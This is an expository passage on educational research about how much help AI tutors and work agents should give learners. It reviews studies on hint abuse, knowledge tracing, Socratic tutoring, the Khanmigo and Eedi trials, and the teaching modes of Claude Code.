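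Koedinger and Aleven saw the assistance dilemma, or how much help to give a student, as a basic open problem. Supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning have disagreed about it for decades. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the pair's research centre, argues that neither side will prove simply right. The best amount of help depends on the lesson's purpose and on what the student already knows.

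Which kind of help works better can depend on what the student already knows. In experiments with trade apprentices, Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues found that beginners learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, while the reverse was true for more experienced apprentices. They called this the expertise reversal effect. Their explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner who tries to solve a problem uses that capacity to search for a method, and an example frees it for understanding. Someone with experience already has a method, so reading the example and reconciling it with what she knows takes up attention without helping her learn.

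The shop owner may therefore learn most in her first month by reading a finished forecast with every line explained. The same explanations would get in her way two years later. An agent that gave everyone the same level of help would not suit most people, and it would eventually stop suiting the rest as they gained skill.

Help that makes practice go better can make learning worse. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them remember. These include spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problem, and recalling something instead of rereading it. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled 81 percent and the others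 75 percent. A week later, the rereaders recalled 42 percent and the others 56 percent.

The usual explanation is that remembering is a skill that needs practice, and rereading doesn't provide any. The same-day tests in many AI trials could mislead in the same way.

An owner who has to produce her own estimate before seeing the agent's is practising recall, and because the forecasts are monthly, her practice is spread out. But not every difficulty is desirable. Fetching bank statements is slow, for example, and is still worth handing to the agent. Making her guess also won't help much if she has no idea how to begin.

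### Clicking through to the answer

A tutor that offers help in stages also has to deal with learners who skip the stages. In a Cognitive Tutor, a stuck student can ask for increasingly specific hints, the last of which gives the answer so that nobody stays stuck. Aleven and Koedinger found that students often clicked quickly through the earlier hints to reach the answer.

Ryan Baker and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, called this behaviour "gaming the system". In a 2004 study, they found that students who did it often scored lower on a later test than students who never did, even after allowing for prior knowledge. The students chose to behave this way, so boredom or dislike of mathematics may explain part of the gap. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines later showed that reading the last hint can be useful. Some students studied it as a worked example, and the time they spent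 thinking about it helped to predict how much they learned. The two programmers who let an AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood may have been doing much the same.

The hint abuse that researchers saw in the 2000s closely resembles the Turkish students' asking "What is the answer?" A personal agent makes getting the answer even easier, because its owner doesn't have to click through any hints. She can tell the agent to finish the forecast, and she has the right to.

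### How much tutoring achieves

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote that tutoring could raise students' achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to lift an average student above 98 percent of an ordinary class. He challenged educators to find an equally effective method that schools could afford, and promoters of educational software have cited him ever since. Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy makes an AI tutor, called a 2023 talk "The Two Sigma Solution".

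Paul von Hippel went back to the evidence in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. Bloom had relied on the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who ran small randomized experiments in which children spent three weeks learning probability or map-making. The tutored children really did score about two standard deviations higher than children taught as a whole class. But several things besides tutoring contributed:

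- Tutored children who did badly on a weekly quiz got corrections and then another quiz, which gave them about an hour more teaching a week. Another group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and it beat the ordinary class by about 1.1 SD. About half of the two sigma therefore came from testing and feedback.
- The final test covered only the three weeks' material, which was new to the children. Tutoring raises scores by an average of 0.84 SD on narrow tests like this and by 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones.
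- The tutors may have held children to a higher standard. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, the researcher Kurt VanLehn writes that tutored children needed 90 percent on a quiz to move on, while those in the classroom group needed 80 percent. Von Hippel describes the two pass marks differently, as belonging to the two dissertations, so this point is less certain.

A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies of tutoring found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and no study reached two standard deviations. This is still a large effect for education, enough to move an average student past about 64 percent of the comparison group.

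VanLehn's 2011 review compared the effectiveness of human and computer tutors, measuring each against students who learned the same content without tutoring. Its findings differed from the common belief that tutoring becomes more effective as it responds to smaller pieces of a student's work and that human tutors are far more effective than computer tutors.

| Kind of tutoring | What the tutor responds to | Effect size |
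|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | Anything the student says or does | 0.79 SD |
| Step-based software | Each step of the student's working | 0.76 SD |
| Substep-based software | The reasoning within each step | 0.40 SD |
| Answer-based software | Only the final answer | 0.31 SD |

The figure for answer-based software comes from *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a University of Pennsylvania course page on VanLehn's results. The substep figure comes from Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016). They note that VanLehn's average for all intelligent tutoring software (step-based and substep-based) was 0.58 SD, so the popular summary that software nearly equals a human tutor holds only for the step-based kind. The human average also comes from only ten studies and falls to 0.68 SD without Anania's.

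Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring software and found a median effect of 0.66 SD. Evaluations that used tests written locally to match the lessons showed much more improvement than those that used standardized tests. Other reviews, mostly of mathematics software in schools, found almost no effect, and one reported an average of 0.05 SD across 34 comparisons.

This disagreement matters a great deal to a school that wants better mathematicians, but less to the shop owner, who wants only the narrow skill of forecasting her own shop's balance. The gap between the last row of the table and the second is more useful for her agent. An agent that only tells her the right balance at the end is like answer-based software, while one that responds to her estimate for each customer, order and bill is closer to the software that did well. All this software predates large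 language models, and tutors built on those have been tested in separate trials.

### Estimating what a learner knows

To reduce help at the right time, a tutor has to know what the learner can do alone. Tutoring software often relies on knowledge tracing, which uses a learner's right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that she has mastered a skill. Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon developed the standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in the 1990s. It treats each skill as either mastered or not mastered.

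Take one part of the shop owner's forecasting, which is remembering the bills that fall due only a few times a year. Each month, the agent asks for her estimate before showing its own and checks whether she included those bills. The four numbers, invented for this example, are:

- Starting mastery, *P* = 0.30: the chance that she already has the skill.
- Learning rate, *t* = 0.10: the chance that she acquires it in any one month's practice, if she hasn't already.
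- Slip, *s* = 0.10: the chance that she gets it wrong despite having the skill, perhaps because she was in a hurry.
- Guess, *g* = 0.20: the chance that she gets it right without the skill, perhaps because a reminder from the tax office happened to be on her desk.

Suppose she includes the tax. Either she has the skill and didn't slip, which had a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or she lacks it and was lucky, which had a probability of 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The chance that she has the skill is the first as a share of both:

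*P*(mastered, given a right answer) = *P*(1 − *s*) / [*P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*g*] = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

She may also have learned something from doing it, so the model adds the learning rate (0.10) times the probability that she didn't already have the skill (0.34). This raises the estimate from 0.66 to about 0.69.

Now suppose she forgets the tax. Either she has the skill and slipped (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03) or she lacks it and wasn't lucky (0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56):

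*P*(mastered, given a wrong answer) = *Ps* / [*Ps* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *g*)] = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 0.05

After the same allowance for learning, the estimate is about 0.15.

If she gets it right three months in a row, the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.69, then 0.92, then 0.98. Cognitive Tutors treat a skill as mastered at 0.95, so by this standard the agent could stop asking about the tax after the third month. If she gets it right in the first month and wrong in the second, the estimate returns to about 0.30.

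School software can estimate the four numbers from thousands of students. A personal agent has one user who makes twelve forecasts a year, so it would have to start from numbers estimated from other people, which may not fit her.

The larger problem arises when the agent does the step itself. The formula then has no answer of hers to use, so the estimate goes stale. Two ways of keeping it up to date would make it worse. If the software counted the agent's correct forecasts as hers, the estimate would be 0.98 after three months in which she had made no forecasts. If it only added the learning rate each month, as though receiving a forecast were as good as practising, the estimate would be 0.80 after a year.

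The standard model also leaves out forgetting. If the owner reaches 0.98 and then hands the forecasts to the agent for a year, the estimate will still be 0.98. If the model assumed a 5 percent chance of losing the skill in each month without practice, the estimate would fall to about 0.53. That 5 percent is a guess, and the agent can only check it by occasionally asking her to do the step alone.

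Help also makes it harder to tell what the owner can do alone. If the agent asks which bills come only a few times a year and she then remembers the tax, the question helped her remember. Cognitive Tutors deal with this by scoring the first attempt at each step and counting a request for a hint as a wrong answer. An agent could likewise record the owner's estimate before it asks her anything.

Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, describe a "fading problem" that human teachers and AI share. Generative AI adapts its help from one message to the next, so it is hard to tell how much support a learner is getting, let alone when to take it away. The paper recommends that agents distinguish finishing a task from lasting mastery, but doesn't test a way to do so. Spacing out the evidence would help, since three good forecasts in three different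 months are better evidence of mastery than three in one afternoon.

### A tutor that raises and lowers its help

In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) present CoMeT, a programming tutor that follows the contingent rule within a conversation. Most earlier tutors built on language models gave a fixed level of help, such as hints but never code. Hou and colleagues argue that this confuses how much of the work the tutor does with how much the learner has to decide. CoMeT may write all the code, but it has to ask the learner about the important decisions first.

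The researchers list those decisions in advance for each task. One task is a bus-fare calculator, and the learner has to decide, for example, whether 9:00 exactly counts as peak time. When a learner is stuck on a decision, or tells the tutor to write the code before settling it, the tutor works through up to four levels of help:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
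2. It asks the same question with a specific hint.
3. It works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply the reasoning to their own.
4. It makes that one decision itself, explains why, and carries on.

As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor drops back to the first level. The learner can't skip levels by asking the tutor to "just write it", because requests for help and requests for code count towards the same total. The third level draws on research into "productive failure", which found that struggling with a problem before being taught is useful only if something afterwards pulls the attempts together.

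In the test, 131 adults each did three Python tasks, one with this tutor, one with an assistant that answered or wrote code on request, and one with a tutor that only asked questions. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and the researchers varied the order. Both tutors held back help but made exceptions for learners who said they were giving up or had been stuck too long.

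| | Assistant that answers | Tutor that only asks | Tutor that adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, as rated by learners (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to build something | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Lines of code it wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |

Learners reported about as much effort with the adjusting tutor as with the one that only asked questions. They were less frustrated than with the question-only tutor, but more frustrated than with the assistant. They asked the adjusting tutor to build things as often as they asked the assistant, so having to make decisions first didn't discourage them from asking.

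Hou and colleagues also report that the adjusting tutor gave away the full answer in 6 percent of sessions, against 16 percent for the tutor that only asked questions and 60 percent for the assistant. The comparison with the assistant is misleading because they counted every assistant session that produced a complete program, but counted tutor sessions only when the escape route opened. The adjusting tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the assistant did, 0.89 per session against 0.84. The two differed in how much the learner had to decide before the code appeared.

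The experiment also shows how hard it is to know when to reduce help. After the tutor's first question, the learner's next message resolved the difficulty only 37 percent of the time, and this share fell with each further question. The researchers examined 515 occasions on which the tutor reduced its help, and only 282 of them followed an actual answer. In the other cases, the learner had often pasted in a corrected plan or program without replying, and some learners just wrote that it was fine.

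Hou and colleagues judged whether the tutor had been right to step back by checking whether it later had to make the decision after all. This happened in 30 percent of cases where the learner had explained the decision and 20 percent where the learner only gave an assurance. It happened in 65 percent of cases where the learner had written at length about a different decision, although there were only 20 such cases. The researchers conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply concerns the right decision, and that its length or depth doesn't matter.

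That conclusion goes too far, because the measure doesn't capture understanding. A learner who writes "it's fine" may have found the answer or may have stopped caring and guessed. Knowledge tracing would not count such a reply as evidence, which seems the safer rule for a personal agent.

Most importantly, nobody tested the learners afterwards without the tutor. The analysis also left out 30 of the 162 people who began because they didn't finish all three tasks, and they may have been the ones who found the tutors hardest to tolerate. Hou and colleagues say they don't know whether the adjusting tutor improves retention. They propose using it throughout a course, then testing learners without it after a delay.

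## Do AI tutors teach more than ordinary practice?

In several trials, students learned more with a tutor built on a large language model than in ordinary lessons. When the comparison group practised the same material with good software, the AI tutor added little, and sometimes had no detectable benefit. The tutors with better results had students try a problem first, then worked through the mistake with them.

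*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 studies by November that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, found that students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

### Compared with ordinary lessons

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. The trial randomly assigned half of the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and seldom gives solutions, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. The other classes had their usual lessons,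 and their teachers had attended the same training.

An outside firm wrote and scored the tests. The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Those who started one SD above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD, and those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD.

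Both sets of classes had the same number of maths lessons, so extra teaching time doesn't explain the gain. But the Gemini classes also got new devices, pair work and a new lesson plan, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

A Harvard experiment held an AI tutor to a harder standard by comparing it with good teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025), as described in Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), gave undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed class where students took an active part and one with an AI tutor made for the course. Students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson.

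However, the students took the test immediately after each lesson, so we can't tell from the result which lesson they would have remembered better a week later.

Students can also do worse with an AI assistant than without one. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The others taught the same courses without it. The assistant made students less engaged and lowered their grades.

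Liu also studied Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who did less. The comparison wasn't randomized, and as Barshay points out, the pupils who practised more may have been keener.

### Compared with practice software

Earlier practice software also outperformed ordinary lessons, so they are a fairly easy comparison for AI tutors. To measure what the AI adds, researchers have to compare an AI tutor with the same practice without the AI.

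The largest test so far was of Khanmigo, the guardrailed tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, and ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software with no conversational AI.

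Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than other pupils. The effect was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. These averages include the many pupils who left the sessions as their scores improved. The estimated gain was 0.14 SD for pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year.

The AI probably contributed little to this. Each hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found about 0.005 SD an hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classes that used practice time most efficiently. The earlier figures come from a separate, non-randomized study, so Khanmigo may have helped somewhat.

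Pupils also rarely used the tutor. Although 96 percent of them tried it, the median pupil wrote to it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low found that 39 percent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on ready-made prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

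In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself when an exercise loaded. The change had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to the tutor, probably because they could still ignore the window.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment in the same district, which compared one maths program with and without its AI. More than 6,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 practised for one class period, all with videos, exercises and immediate marking. After a mistake, pupils without AI saw a worked solution. Pupils with AI got a step-by-step walkthrough of their first mistake, then a mixture of walkthroughs and worked solutions for later mistakes. They could also ask for a hint on how to start.

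The researchers also required a random half of the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a simple form of mastery learning. They randomly assigned each pupil to practise one of two topics and tested every pupil on both about a week later, to separate what pupils had learned by practising from what they already knew.

Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points. A week later, though, pupils who had followed the rule did no better on the test than pupils who hadn't. Software that uses knowledge tracing should therefore treat several right answers in one sitting as weak evidence of mastery.

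The AI made pupils slower but more accurate. Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer the next question correctly after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer.

A week later, 40.2 percent of these pupils answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those who had the rule but no AI. The gain was about 0.06 SD and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.065). It is small, but the practice itself raised scores on this question by only about 4 points. Among pupils without the rule, the AI made almost no difference to test scores.

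### Compared with an explanation

One possible reason a walkthrough would teach more than a worked solution is that an AI can explain each person's own mistake. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested this explanation against the idea that people learn more by correcting the mistake themselves.

They recruited 400 American adults online, with an average age of 40, and kept only people who couldn't write an equation for a fence around a field with a river on one side. Each person then practised three similar problems. One was about a fence with a gate, one about a fence with dividers inside it, and one about a fence made of two materials with different prices. After each attempt, they got one of four kinds of feedback:

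- the correct equation and nothing else
- the correct equation with a diagram and a standard explanation
- the same, plus two or three sentences from an AI about their own mistake
- a chat with an AI tutor that withheld the equation and asked simpler questions until they found it, or told them after six replies.

Teachers call the last method Socratic tutoring. In one session, the problem was a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and the participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the total would be without the gate, and the participant wrote 2*x* + 2*y*. The tutor then asked how the gate changed that. After one more mistake, the participant arrived at 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. People in this group corrected 64 percent of their mistakes this way.

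Everyone then took a test. It included harder versions of the three practice problems.

| Feedback | Score on harder versions | Practice time | Frustration (1–6) | "Prepared me well" (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 min | 3.13 | 3.80 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 min | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Explanation of own mistake | 42% | 7.3 min | 3.05 | 4.14 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 13.3 min | 2.53 | 4.67 |

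People who had Socratic tutoring scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups together (p = 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05). They did no better on a question like the one about the river, or on one that combined several features, so the tutoring improved only what they had practised.

Explaining each person's own mistake had no detectable benefit over the standard explanation. The group that got the personalized explanations scored lower, though the difference may be due to chance. People rated explanations as more helpful than the answer alone, but explanations did not reliably raise their scores. Ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor guide to how much people learn from feedback.

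Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutoring would teach no more than explanations and would be more burdensome. Instead, people found it 0.39 SD less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. The programmers in Hou and colleagues' study found tutoring more frustrating, but the alternative was an assistant that wrote the code for them, so correcting a mistake may still be more pleasant than reading about it.

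Someone who got only the correct answers could have practised several more problems in the six minutes that tutoring added, and might have learned as much as someone who was tutored. Asher and colleagues predict that tutoring would still be better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this. They also don't know how much people remembered later, because the test came within minutes.

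### Compared with human tutors

Eedi, a British maths platform, tested a similar kind of tutor against people. Its questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a particular misconception, so a pupil's wrong answer is a good indication of why they went wrong. The tutor starts a chat only after a wrong answer. The chat stays on that misconception and ends when the pupil has resolved it or stops making progress.

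Eedi's *AI in Education #7* describes the first trial, which Eedi and Google DeepMind ran with 165 pupils in 2025. After a mistake, a pupil got either a fixed hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which an AI drafted the messages and a human tutor approved or changed each one. Pupils answered the next question, on a related idea, correctly 66 percent of the time after a chat with the supervised AI, 60 percent after a chat with a human tutor and 56 percent after a hint.

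Eedi's explanation is that the experienced human tutors spotted the misconception and fixed it quickly, while the AI asked pupils to work out where they had gone wrong. But the trial was small, and the next question came very soon after the chat. The human supervisors may also have made the AI look better than it was, so these results don't show how well it would teach alone. Eedi reports that the supervisors sent about three-quarters of the AI's messages unchanged, but that 44 percent of their changes were about pace, for instance when its questions frustrated a pupil. The AI also tended to keep asking questions after the pupil had understood.

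In *Launched*, Eedi announced a second trial, with 1,525 pupils over 12 weeks. It uses a standardized test and includes one AI tutor that knows each pupil's history and one that doesn't. Comparing the two should show whether a personal agent's knowledge of its user would help it teach. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any by early December.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 1, 2026) reports that AI taught maths quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback.

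### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also teach better by choosing better problems. According to The Hechinger Report, a University of Pennsylvania team studied nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students who volunteered for a five-month online Python course. All had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm set the difficulty of each problem based on the student's answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their chats with the tutor.

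Students given personalized problems did better on the final exam than those given a fixed series. The researchers put the difference at six to nine months of schooling, though Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, called this conversion "not a perfect estimate". Beginners gained the most, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed series.

The students with personalized problems also practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. Problems of the right difficulty may have kept them interested, as the researchers think, but the experiment can't show whether they learned more from each hour or just practised for longer.

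### What the better tutors had in common

The best-supported difference between the better and worse tutors is that the better ones responded to mistakes without waiting for the learner to ask. Eedi's tutor, the Socratic tutor and the AI in the second Tennessee experiment all did this. Khanmigo depended on pupils to seek help, and mostly they didn't. Opening its window automatically changed nothing, so the response probably has to be part of the exercise, something the learner must deal with before going on.

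Practising until they succeed seems to help learners only if they also get useful help with their mistakes. The three-in-a-row rule gave pupils more practice but no lasting gain, and the only sign of a gain came when the rule was combined with the AI. In the fence experiment, each mistake that a person corrected with the tutor was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher than a mistake left uncorrected. That is only a correlation within one group, and people who could follow the tutor's questions were probably quicker learners anyway.

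There is less direct evidence that learners should make an attempt before they get help. Eedi's tutor and the Socratic tutor both required an attempt first, and the Turkish students who could ask for answers straight away learned less. But none of these trials compared the same tutor with and without this requirement. In the second Tennessee experiment, pupils could ask for a hint before they started, and got a two-option question about the first step. That hint seems to account for most of the AI's small advantage on the question after a first mistake. An early question that still makes the learner think may therefore do little harm, unlike an early answer.

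Comparing the sizes of these effects can be misleading because the trials used different tests and ran for different lengths of time. The Socratic tutor's gain of 0.24 SD, three or four times the gain in the Khanmigo trial, was measured with three questions very similar to those people had just practised. The Khanmigo trial used a broad standardized test, on which tutoring usually appears less effective. Short trials can also miss a benefit or exaggerate one. Eedi's two-year trial of its whole platform found no clear effect after six months, but gains of 0.17 SD after a year and about 0.3 SD after two.

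Some of these questions should become clearer after 2027. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials in English schools. One will compare a chatbot's guided mode with its standard mode and with revision without AI, and pupils will take a test without AI one or two weeks later.

### From pupils to adults at work

Most of these trials involved children in classrooms, with a teacher present and time set aside for practice. Even there, most pupils made little use of a tutor they could ignore. Adults with a personal agent have no teacher and usually have other work to do, so they may ignore its teaching more often. They may also have a better reason to learn, because the problems are their own. The fence experiment is the only one of these trials that studied adults outside a school or university, and it paid them to finish one session of about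 20 minutes.

The Socratic tutor improved only the skill people had practised. That would disappoint a maths teacher, but it matters less at work, where a shop owner who practises on her own forecasts wants to get better at those forecasts. The agent also doesn't have to invent suitable exercises, because her work supplies them, although it can't make that work easier for her.

Experience probably matters more. The fence experiment excluded 470 people who could already solve the first problem, and students who already knew Python gained nothing extra from personalized problems. Many adults are competent at most of their job, so they would probably benefit most when learning skills that are new to them. Spending twice as long on a task the owner can already do would be a poor use of her time.

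At work, the correct answer is also seldom known in advance. In most of these trials, the software already had the correct answer, so it could recognise a mistake at once and keep working with the learner until they corrected it. The shop owner's agent can see straight away that she has left out the tax bill, and can ask about it until she finds it. But if she expects a customer to pay in November and the agent predicts December, there is no way to tell which is right until the money arrives. By then she may have forgotten why she expected November.

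## How can an agent teach while it does the work?

Unlike a tutor, an agent has to deliver the forecast, email or working program, and teaching usually slows that work down. An agent can fit teaching into its work in five main ways. It can explain what it is doing, ask the user to try first, leave one step for the user, show users how much they have been handing over, or set aside occasions when they work without it. The evidence for most of these methods is thin and comes mainly from studies involving programming and fractions.

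### Teaching modes that already exist

The large AI companies already offer teaching modes in their chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode asks questions, explains ideas step by step and checks the user's understanding, and is available on every plan. Google's Guided Learning, which the classes in Sierra Leone used, works similarly. The learning mode in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, tries to guide users to their own answers. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that the mode was at first only for universities and users can turn it off at any time.

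These modes suit someone who has sat down to study, because nobody is waiting for the result if she leaves an exercise unfinished. The modes also depend on the model following instructions. OpenAI built study mode by giving ChatGPT written instructions, and accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

Claude Code is closer to a personal agent, because it edits a programmer's files and runs programs for them. Users can switch on one of two teaching styles, Explanatory or Learning. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Engadget that he hoped the styles would help any coder become a "really good engineering manager", someone who may not write most of the code but can see which parts need work. That goal involves learning to direct and check an AI rather than to program unaided.

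### Explaining the work as it goes

In the Explanatory style, Claude Code does the task as usual and adds short notes explaining its choices. According to Anthropic's documentation, each note appears in the conversation in a block labelled Insight, with two or three points about the code. The agent never stops to wait for the user, so the only drawback is a longer response to read.

Reading explanations seems to teach people little. In the web page experiment, students who used the agent got summaries of its edits but still understood their pages much less well than students who had written the code. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave one group of novice programmers finished code with a full explanation. On similar tasks without AI, that group averaged about 32 out of 100, nearly the lowest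 score of the eight groups.

*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIELD, a system meant to make explanations less likely to be wasted. It runs beside Claude Code, which records why it made each change, what alternatives it considered and how confident it was, none of which the finished file would show. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the developer already seems to know, which it can start from code she wrote herself. If an idea looks new to her, SHIELD queues a question for her to answer when she likes. If her answer is weak, it gives her a short lesson and, later, another question.

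This design avoids interrupting people or explaining what they already know. But people can easily ignore a queue, as most pupils ignored Khanmigo. Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested SHIELD in a user study.

A stricter version makes the user do the explaining. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One third worked without AI, one third could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one third could use the same model but had to explain how its code worked before adding it to their program. GPT-4o marked each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another try, and people needed 2.4 tries on average.

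The researcher then switched off the AI, planted a fault that made chosen courses vanish when the page reloaded, and gave everyone 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time to build it | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who fixed the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

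People using the gate took about 16 minutes longer than people with unrestricted AI, but many more of them could then repair their own program. They did no better than people who worked without AI, though groups of 26 are too small to show that the two approaches are equal.

The test also favoured the gate, because the gate's questions were always about how the code handled updates to the application's data, and the planted fault was an error in that handling. People had therefore already practised the relevant idea. They were also repairing a program they had just built, so the result may not hold for other programs or weeks later.

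### Asking for an attempt first

An agent can hold back its answer until the principal has committed to her own, as most of the better tutors did.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues came close to testing this requirement by itself. In one of their techniques, the AI has already solved the problem but reveals the code one step at a time, and the learner has to work out what each step should do before seeing it. Learners who used this technique took about 15 minutes, compared with 10 for those who received the code and explanation, but they later scored 58 out of 100 on their own, compared with 32 for the other group.

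That difference is large, but each group had only about ten people, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.058, against a threshold of 0.007 set for seven comparisons). Another group saw all the code at once and had to predict what it would do at each stage. They scored 54, so perhaps the order matters less than whether the learner has to think.

In a follow-up, 42 students each tried three methods. The step-by-step technique gave them a more accurate idea of what they could do alone than plain code and explanations did. This matters because learners who use AI often overrate their own abilities.

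The technique has a drawback for real work, which usually has more than one good solution. Learners who had a different approach in mind found the questions confusing, and one felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". An agent that asks for an attempt should therefore judge it on its merits, even if it differs from the agent's own plan.

An agent can also get users to attempt a task by delaying help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied help on demand with 124 American graduates. Each puzzle asked them to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. In the middle stage, one group had no help. The other two could click a button to reveal the correct position of one object, which cost about 1.5 or 2.7 cents from their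 bonus.

People with the cheaper help asked for it 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 for people with the more expensive help. Their speed also improved least between the first and last stages, rising by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for people with the more expensive help and 1.95 for people with none. This is weak evidence, since the difference between the cheaper-help and no-help groups was significant only at p < 0.10 on a one-sided test. By the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheaper-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-help group took 92.

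After controlling for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked did not predict improvement. Each additional minute of working alone in the 20-minute stage was associated with final answers that were about 1.5 percent more accurate and 2.5 percent faster.

However, nobody assigned people to wait, and those who waited longer may have been keener or more confident. The help was also unlike a real assistant's, because it gave away part of the answer without explanation. Still, an agent can easily delay its help. It can prepare its own answer while the principal makes her attempt, so the attempt takes some minutes of her time but need not hold up the work for much longer.

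### Leaving one step for the principal

In Claude Code's Learning style, the agent writes the routine code and leaves some of the rest to the user. When it reaches a design decision, such as how the program should handle errors, it marks the place TODO(human) and leaves a few lines for the user to write. It explains what it has built so far, what to write and what to consider, then waits. After the user writes the lines, it makes one comment on them and continues.

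The choice of step is the sensible part of this design. An experienced programmer learns almost nothing from typing routine code, but deciding what should happen when a payment fails gives her practice in the judgment she will need when something goes wrong.

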